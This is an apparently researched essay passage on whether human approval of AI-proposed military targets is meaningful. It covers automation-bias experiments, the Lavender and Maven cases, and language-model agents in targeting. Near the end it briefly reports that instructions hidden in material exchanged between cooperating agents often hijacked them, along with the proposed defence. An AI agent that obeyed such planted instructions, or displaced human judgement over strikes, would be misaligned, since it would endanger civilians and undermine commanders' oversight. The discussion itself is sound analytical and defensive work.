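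Overall accuracy can also hide differences in the kinds of mistakes people make. An officer who approves all 500 vehicles makes 50 mistakes, all of them wrong strikes. Another officer who catches 40 of those errors but refuses 40 real launchers also makes 50 mistakes, but only ten are wrong strikes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating two things that accuracy combines: how well a person can tell right advice from wrong, and how much evidence the person demands before accepting it. Its findings suggest that expertise does not prevent a system's design from shifting the kinds of errors people make.

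According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who are less accurate than an AI system do better if they lean towards accepting its recommendations. An officer who approves strikes on most flagged vehicles may therefore be acting sensibly, if they can still recognise the ones flagged wrongly. How readily they should accept recommendations also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a wrong strike on a family usually does far more harm than a missed launcher.

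### Planting known errors

After a real campaign, investigators often cannot tell which flagged vehicles were misidentified, because the strikes destroyed the evidence. Examiners can instead test the approval process by adding vehicles of known identity to the list, including planted errors such as a drilling rig with a high score. They then calculate the proportions of planted errors and genuine launchers that the officer refuses. They need both figures because an officer who refuses everything will catch every error. An officer who refuses 2% of vehicles at random will refuse about 2% of each group, while a skilled officer will refuse a much larger share of the errors than of the launchers.

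In tests of this kind in other fields, experts missed most of the planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by an AI system and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They noticed 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They did not always act on the errors they noticed, and they revised their own ratings only slightly more often where the AI rating was wrong (21%) than where it was right (17%). A test of targeting officers should therefore record whether they stopped the strike as well as whether they noticed the error.

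Most such tests take place in exercises, where people may be unusually alert. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing reviewers during normal work with harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. This is fairly safe when a bank blocks a false payment, but a failed block in a weapons system could kill someone, so examiners would need to separate the test entries from any live drone or rely on unannounced exercises.

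The choice of planted errors largely determines what the test can show. An obvious error, such as a bright yellow school bus marked as a launcher, tests only whether the officer is paying attention. Lorries carrying pipes test whether the officer can correct the mistakes that the program is likely to make. If the officer's job includes protecting bystanders, some entries should show a genuine launcher with people beside it. Using more planted errors also gives a more precise estimate of how often the officer catches them. An officer who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate between about 20% and 80%. With 25 out of 50, the range narrows to about 35% to 65%.

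### Recording the person's own view first

Planted errors show whether the officer rejects bad advice, but not what the officer would have thought without any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI systems. They conclude that neither how often people agree with the advice nor how often they switch to it shows whether their reliance was appropriate. About half of the studies used two more specific measures, which Schemmer and colleagues had introduced in 2023:

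- Relative self-reliance concerns people who start with a correct judgement and receive wrong advice. It captures how far they keep to their own judgement.
- Relative AI reliance concerns people who start with a wrong judgement and receive correct advice. It captures how far they switch.

Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because that agreement may be a coincidence. They require the person to record a judgement before seeing the advice. The launcher program makes this impossible because it shows the officer only vehicles it has flagged. The headquarters could change that by mixing in unflagged vehicles and asking for the officer's view of each picture before showing the scores. This would take longer, but the officer might find launchers that the program had missed. Evidence on how soldiers would perform is limited, as 20 of the 22 studies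 used participants without relevant expertise.

If no initial judgement is available, investigators can compare the officer with people who worked without the program. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this for court cases in which the AI recommendation was wrong, comparing the number that assisted reviewers corrected with the number that unassisted reviewers got right. The differences were small, but assisted reviewers tended to rely too much on the wrong recommendations.

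*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) values decisions by how much they reveal about the truth, so random choices have no value. In one experiment, the AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, compared with about 15% for the decisions of unaided people and about 30% for the decisions of people who had seen the predictions. People with AI help therefore did better than people alone, but their decisions still left out much of the useful information in the predictions.

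The same idea works with entropy in the launcher attack. If 50 of 500 flags are wrong, there are about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a given flag is right. If an officer refuses ten vehicles and all ten are errors, learning the officer's decisions removes about 15% of that uncertainty, whereas ten random refusals remove none. This measure distinguishes two officers who have the same approval rate and the same score under the original formula, but calculating it requires knowing which flags were wrong.

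### A number for a single strike

These rates all describe many decisions, but an investigator often has to judge just one. An officer who catches 80% of planted errors may still have approved the fatal strike without looking. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge that their entropy share cannot be calculated from a single event, and they propose two other measures for that case.

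One formula estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. In a worked example, a warning system's report alone implies a 72% chance that a signal is real, while the person's own observation alone implies a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. This is much closer to the person's figure than to the system's, and the formula attributes 79% of the information to the person. If an officer had only the program's score to go on, the combined estimate would be the same as the program's, and the officer's share would be zero.

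The other measure compares the person's action with the best one available, given that information and how bad each mistake would be. In the example, the person ignored the warning and the signal turned out to be real. Douer and Meyer still rate the choice as fully reasonable, because an 8% chance did not justify acting on the warning. For an air strike, someone would have to assign values to destroying a launcher, missing one and killing a family, and the rating could change with those values.

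Neither measure distinguishes a careful approval from a careless one. The information share is calculated as if the officer made the best possible use of all the available information, so it describes what the officer could have concluded. If two officers have the same clear picture of a launcher and both approve the strike, they get the same scores, even if one never looked at the picture. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of what each officer did, such as a log of the files they opened or the reasons they wrote down at the time.

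## What experiments show about people who approve machine advice

A log can show that an officer opened a video and spent a minute on it, but not whether the software's advice changed the officer's judgment. Experimenters can test this by recording a person's view before giving them advice and making some of that advice wrong. Most participants have been students or members of the public performing a task on a screen, so the error rates do not apply directly to a military headquarters.

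### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, such as bombing a lorry because software labelled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because the software did not flag it.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an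 AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. But their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate of switching does not by itself show automation bias.

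In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separate the two. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8% of rounds and civilians in 18%, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

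The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a clear effect on the civilians.

These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets also did better in practice, answering 77% correctly against the civilians' 52%, although the adjusted figures allow for this. Each cadet judged only ten aircraft rather than hundreds. The test could detect only errors of commission, whereas the officer in the launcher attack could also have missed launchers among the 500 vehicles that the program never flagged.

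People deferred to the machine much more often in a task that did not let them go back to the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had participants fly a simulated drone to 12 places. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer. It had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random and would contradict theirs half the time. Participants could change their answer before they fired a missile or withdrew.

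| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests they took the stakes seriously. The researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

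Trusting the robot may have been reasonable. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and someone who feels they are guessing would expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with them about half the time, so random advice would look much like good advice. An officer who never finds out what a drone hit has the same difficulty. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was otherwise unlike military work. An officer with a clear picture on the screen, for instance, would not have to rely on memory.

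### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct machine advice, as Douer and Meyer's weaker students did with the strong program. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

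Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of the rounds they counted. These percentages are hard to interpret because the number of rounds suggests that the count includes cases in which the participant had already given the right answer and the AI then agreed. Someone who keeps a right answer in such a case has not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

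Even so, telling officers to be more sceptical of the software can endanger civilians, for example if they dismiss a correct warning that a bus is full of people.

### Why people give way

Checking advice takes attention, and people who are short of time may rely on the advice instead of looking for themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. People also have less reason to check a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of better software may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

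A second mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. The officer in the launcher attack saw the program's score together with the picture, and so started from the idea that the vehicle was a launcher. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments had to give their own answer before seeing any advice. The results may therefore understate how strongly advice influences people who see it from the start, though neither experiment compared the two orders.

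In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, participants who changed their answer after the robot disagreed had been less confident at the start (49 out of 100 on average) than those who kept theirs (66). When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points, although the agreement was random and gave them no information about whether they were right. An officer's confidence after seeing a high score is therefore poor evidence that the officer had independent grounds for it.

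Overruling an adviser can also bring social disapproval. Holbrook and colleagues' talking robots objected when participants stuck to their answer and thanked them when they changed it, but this had only a small effect. People reversed 68% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, so belief in its competence probably mattered more than politeness. These results don't measure the consequences a lieutenant could face for refusing a target that a colonel wants to hit.

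Developers can also remove reasons for operators to disagree with a system before it reaches them. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points out that armed forces test such systems together with their operators. Suppose operators keep rejecting correct identifications because something beside the target looks like a school bus but is not one. If developers hide the misleading detail, operators will accept the machine's answer and the test results will improve. Each change may be sensible, but together they make it easier for operators to do less and accept the output. Her argument is a thought experiment, but it gives investigators a reason to ask what earlier versions of the screen showed and why someone changed it.

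### Moral advice and the feeling of having decided

The aircraft and drone experiments concerned facts, whereas *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about what to do when the facts are settled. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. Total deaths would be about six million if they sacrificed all the soldiers and about four million if they sacrificed all the civilians.

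Each cadet chose once without advice. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share who changed was almost the same with robot advisers (49%) as with human ones (48%). When the adviser next recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their first choice. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because they had to think again.

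Many cadets explained their choices with reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to accept risk. At either stage, no more than 8% of the explanations amounted to "I followed the adviser". One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People can adopt a recommendation and sincerely explain it in their own terms, so a sound reason in an officer's log is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it seems. The reason is stronger evidence if the officer wrote it down before seeing the advice.

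Psychologists also study the sense of agency, a person's feeling of controlling their actions and their effects. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) measured it in two ways in an experiment on obedience. Participants either chose freely whether to give another person a painful shock or acted on an experimenter's orders. They rated their own responsibility and, after each action, estimated a short time interval. Researchers use such estimates because people tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they feel in control. The two measures capture different things and may disagree.

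In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers examined whether an AI's "moral behavior" affected the cadets' decisions and sense of agency.

People's sense of having made a decision can differ from their actual part in it, so it is useful to study the two together. A participant who reverses a correct answer after random advice may feel entirely in charge, while an officer who has carefully weighed a strike under orders may feel little control over it. The feeling affects how people behave and how they live with what they have done, but an officer who testifies that "it was my decision" may only be describing that feeling.

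### How observers divide causality

Outsiders who learn of a harmful event also judge who caused it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied these judgements among people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100, and the two ratings did not have to add up to 100. The table gives the average ratings for four versions of the story.

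| Story | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI system to hack accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| A person tells an AI system to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 51 | 80 |
| An AI system tells a person to hack accounts, and the person does | 84 | 56 |
| An AI system tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack accounts | 93 | 27 |

In the third story, the AI instructs and the human executes, so it is the closest to the case of an officer who carries out a program's proposal. Participants saw the person as the main cause even though the AI had supplied both the goal and the method. They also blamed the person more than the AI, at 87 against 57. Yet when they judged how likely the losses would have been without the person and without the AI, their answers did not differ significantly, so they seem to have regarded both as about equally necessary.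 Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as more autonomous and therefore freer to depart from an instruction.

The person in the story knew what hacking was and could have declined, but an officer approving a real strike may not be free to decline or know what the strike will destroy. The story also told participants who had done what, so they did not have to work it out themselves.

The ratings also shifted when the person's conduct stayed the same. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the person asked only for money, the person's causal rating dropped from 51 to 25. Describing the machine in more detail cannot change what the person decided, so observers' ratings don't prove who decided. They may be a fair guide to public reaction, and they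 suggest that people will tend to blame the officer who acts on a machine's instruction, however little the officer contributed.

### What might restore judgement

Attempts to improve people's use of AI advice have had mixed results. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. A military force that adds a safeguard to its approval process therefore needs to test whether the safeguard works in that process.

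The best military evidence on training is that West Point cadets followed wrong advice at a rate of 8%, compared with 18% for civilians. Because these were two existing groups, the difference is an upper guess at what a West Point education might achieve, not a measured effect of a course. Training adds no time to each decision, but it may need to cover the rejection of good advice separately, since Kahn and colleagues argue that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other.

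Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overtrust with similar measures in a healthy-meal planning task. But Holbrook and colleagues' own participants gave an answer before the robot spoke, and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Judging first therefore seems to offer little protection when people have weak evidence and low confidence.

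An officer could be shown evidence instead of a verdict, such as the video, the time of each image and any conflicting reports, without a label saying "launcher". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Error rates were low in the West Point rounds where cadets could check the answer themselves, and very high in the drone simulation, where nobody could. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap was due to the evidence.

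Limiting the number of cases an officer judges per hour would directly address the shortage of attention, but none of the experiments described here varied that number or showed how long an officer needs for each case. To find out, a force would have to plant errors among the cases, give officers different workloads, and compare how many errors they catch.

The delay is easier to estimate. In the launcher attack, one officer's 500 reviews took six and a quarter hours. If the officer spent another 30 seconds per vehicle on an unaided first judgement, the reviews would take almost ten and a half hours. With a limit of 20 vehicles an hour, the officer would have three minutes for each and would need 25 hours in total, during which launchers could move or fire.

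Four officers working in parallel could keep to that limit and still finish in the original time. A large force may have little trouble supplying them. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven targeting software needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Such a corps could add several reviewers for each one it has now and still need far fewer people than the 2003 cell did.

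## Cases in which a person approves targets that a machine proposed

An investigator of the launcher attack could look up every score, refusal and review time. For real campaigns, the public has mostly officials' statements, leaks and interviews with unnamed officers, and armed forces dispute much of what these contain. The same tests apply, but many of the findings about how much an officer decided hold only if a particular account is true.

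### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff have used software to find targets. A program called the Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to the enemy and recommends them to an analyst, who may pass them on for attack. Lavender is a database that links tens of thousands of Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch says in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

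In November 2023, the Israeli military wrote on its website that the Gospel program gives recommendations to a researcher, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A match rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, since it also rises when analysts stop checking the recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day in the fighting of 2021. A single team working around the clock could spend about a week on each target at the old rate, but only about 14 minutes at the new one. The military may have added staff, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target.

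The evidence about Lavender is more detailed and more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 men. About two weeks into the war, according to these accounts, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. Commanders then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men.

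The military rejected much of this account.

| Subject | What the officers said | What the Israeli military answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's function | It rates people and marks suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives; the military does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Review of each target | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition |
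| Harm to civilians | Commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior ones | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

The military described the review analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did in practice, so both accounts may be accurate. Their accounts of what Lavender is are harder to reconcile, and outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without the software or its records. Separate reporting gives some support to the officers' account of how much civilian harm was permitted. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed but that its forces had continued to obey the law.

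If the officers' account is accurate, their approvals met the causal test, because an attack on a person Lavender had marked still needed an officer's approval. The approvals fail most of the other tests, and one officer said he had "zero added value" as a human. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers checked only the target's sex. An officer who heard a woman's voice on the phone could stop the strike, but a civil defence worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's, or a man who had inherited a militant's phone, would have passed. The officer therefore decided whether the target was male and approved everything else in name only.

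Critics often quote the 10% error rate, which across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. That figure is correct only if the sample represents the whole list, and it is not a count of deaths, since Israel did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate also depends on the score at which someone counted as a militant, so a sample taken at a high threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one. According to the officers, commanders asked for more targets and sometimes accepted lower scores on days when they had too few.

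People made that choice, along with several others that affected who died. Engineers chose the examples from which the program learned, and one source told +972 that these included civil defence workers. Commanders set the threshold, accepted the results of the sample, and decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. According to the officers, they also attacked many of the men at home, using another program that reported when a target had entered his family's house. Attacking the men there made it likely that their relatives would die too.

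On this account, the software in effect chose which men to attack, but commanders still directed the campaign by deciding how certain to be and how many bystanders to put at risk. The officer who had 20 seconds to review each target had little influence on any of these decisions. If the military's account is right, analysts re-examined each name and made the decision themselves. A commentator told Responsible Statecraft that people approving targets could be "simply rubber stamping" them, and urged the public to press Israel on what its human review involves. Logs of which files analysts opened and how often they rejected a name would reveal much about that review.

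### Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), citing senior US officials, reports that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The use of AI in the campaign as a whole is therefore well documented, but this does not show that AI proposed any particular target.

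After striking about 1,000 targets on the first day, US and Israeli forces struck about 12,000 more within a month, or roughly 400 a day, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. But the rate of strikes does not show how long reviews took, because staff can review targets long before a war. US Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but how thorough that review was remains one of the open questions about the worst strike of the first day.

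On that morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The school, which had its own website, was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

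The Pentagon has published no findings. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry was almost finished and that officials would hold it back until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on October 20 that the investigation was continuing and the results would come out in due time, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026).

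Leaks and press investigations agree that the mistake began with the target data. In March, the Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. A later Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry, which still described a naval facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

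Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict.

- In March, sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault. Just Security reported that investigators were considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system or both, and that officials thought an AI cause unlikely.
- The strike came days after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Lawfare notes that this led to speculation that Claude was partly to blame. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, early findings suggested that a chatbot such as Claude had played no decisive role in choosing the target.
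- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished review who named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, together with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that goes further than the findings.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

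These reports may conflict less than they seem to, because AI could have played a part in several ways. It could have created the error, for example by classifying a school as a military building from a picture, though none of the reports describes this. It could have passed on a human error by taking the outdated entry from the database and placing it high on a list, which would fit both the March accounts that blamed humans and the later report that Maven recommended the site. Or staff could have relied on the software's output and skipped checks they would otherwise have made, which is the most likely meaning of "overreliance".

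It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The wrong entry was already in the database, and a planner working by hand could have picked it. A slower process might have left time to compare old and new satellite images, which would have shown the wall and the separate entrance, but slower processes had missed the school for years. The published evidence is enough to conclude that a human record-keeping failure was a cause of the strike and that AI may have contributed, but not to call the strike an AI error.

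The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that shows only that somebody approved the strike. Semafor notes that people who saw only the old information, and did not compare new satellite images with earlier ones, had no obvious reason to question the site's military label. The approval therefore fails the test of independent information. It also fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test of tracking, under which the presence of children at the target should have changed what the user believed. Children were there, but on the reported facts the person approving the strike did not learn this from the process, which would fail the tracking test even if it had involved no AI.

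US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If someone did skip it, that human decision probably affected the outcome more than the final approval did. An investigator should find out who had the authority to require vetting, and whether they skipped it because of the campaign's pace or their confidence in Maven.

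The Minab case is also a poor argument for simply using less software, because a program that searched for the building's address might have found the school's website. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. But staff might then stop searching themselves and depend on whatever the program looks up.

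### AI agents that choose what to look up

Maven and the Gospel select and rank targets, but an AI agent built on a language model can also decide how to investigate. An operator gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model breaks the goal into steps, queries databases or directs sensors, assesses the results and repeats the cycle until it treats the goal as met.

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents take over two parts of human judgement, initiative and interpretation. Initiative includes choosing what to look up and when to consult a person, and interpretation is working out what the material means. In her example, a commander says that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. The agent searches all the available data and finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing. Nobody had told it to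 look for blue, and an officer who reads its answer may not know what else it considered.

Two other features make the person's influence harder to trace. An agent breaks a commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change, and it keeps a memory that affects later choices. If tree shade altered a vehicle's apparent colour last time, for instance, the agent might go ahead with lower confidence this time. The agent could therefore treat two cases differently even though they look identical to an officer, who could not easily tell whether it had made a mistake or used something relevant from its memory.

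Davidovic sees no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the company Anduril, relies on a language model in this way. She expects armed forces to adopt such agents soon, and points to a US strategy of January 2026 that calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Her argument runs as follows:

1. Human judgement matters in an attack only if it helps explain why the attack happened as it did. It is not enough that the attack needed a person's approval.
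2. Two things mainly explain why forces strike one target and not another: the aims of the mission, and the data that identify and assess possible targets.
3. When agents combine the data and manage the battle, they process both. They turn the aims into tasks, and they select and interpret the data.
4. A person who approves the result is reasoning about material that an agent chose, so that person's judgement explains little about the outcome.

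Davidovic argues that even when a person makes the final decision to attack, the information the machine provided may best explain a mistake. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor, acting in good faith, charges an innocent person. She made the formal decision, but the best explanation of the mistake is what the police officer included and left out.

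Another objection is that people could supervise the agents while they work. Davidovic replies that agents process too much material for anyone to follow in real time, so the supervisors would need further agents to help them. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected rather than whether to attack a building.

The first step of Davidovic's argument is sound and improves on the but-for test, which every compulsory approval passes. The third step is less secure, because if a commander asks for rocket launchers and the agent finds them, the commander's aim still explains a great deal. How much the agent determines depends on how many targets fit that aim and how far its account of them departs from the evidence. The prosecutor could also have asked whether the suspect had an alibi. An officer who has time to ask such a question, and can check the answer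 against the original video, may still make the decision. Her conclusion holds for an officer who sees only what the agent has prepared.

She considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, fixed rules that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also advises governments not to rely on human approval as a safeguard where it has no effect, because this distracts from measures that might work.

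*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, not yet built, for the Brazilian armed forces. A central agent divides each request among specialised agents, each with access to only some data and tools. The agents may assess threats, rank targets and suggest countermeasures, but they may not carry out attacks themselves, and a person must approve any recommendation that would affect weapons. Each recommendation comes with evidence that can be traced to its sources, so that the person can use their own judgement to accept or reject it.

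The gate puts a person in the loop, and the chain of evidence is more useful than a score alone because it would let an officer discover that a claim about a building rests on a seven-year-old photograph. But the chain covers only the sources that the agents consulted. In Davidovic's example, everything the police officer told the prosecutor could have been true and traceable, and the account would still have omitted the alibi. An officer at the gate would also need to know which sources the agents did not open, which other targets they considered, and what evidence counted against the recommendation.

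Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override the agents and how long approval takes, but they list both figures under the cost of human oversight. A developer trying to reduce that cost would aim for fewer overrides and faster approvals, and would score best if officers immediately approved every recommendation. Planting errors among the recommendations would guard against this.

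An enemy might also influence which targets reach the officer for approval. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents, including instructions hidden in the material they exchange, succeeded up to 100% of the time when the agents lacked adequate safeguards. An officer could then approve a target that did not come from the commander's aims or an honest reading of the evidence. Braga and colleagues' design would keep outside material separate from commands and require every instruction to come from an authenticated source.

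### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument about nominal approval became a practical matter in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on February 26 that the company could not in good conscience agree to the Pentagon's request. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same week that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

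The department rejected the safeguards, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made a contract with OpenAI (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*). Anthropic went to court. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain label in a parallel case. Claude still had a role in the war despite the dispute, because it was part of Maven when the campaign began.

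On autonomous weapons, both sides said they wanted a person involved, but they disagreed about who should set the limit and whether it belonged in a contract. Neither side's statement specified what the person would have to know or do. Lavender, as the officers described it, would be allowed under a ban on fully autonomous weapons because a person approved each name.

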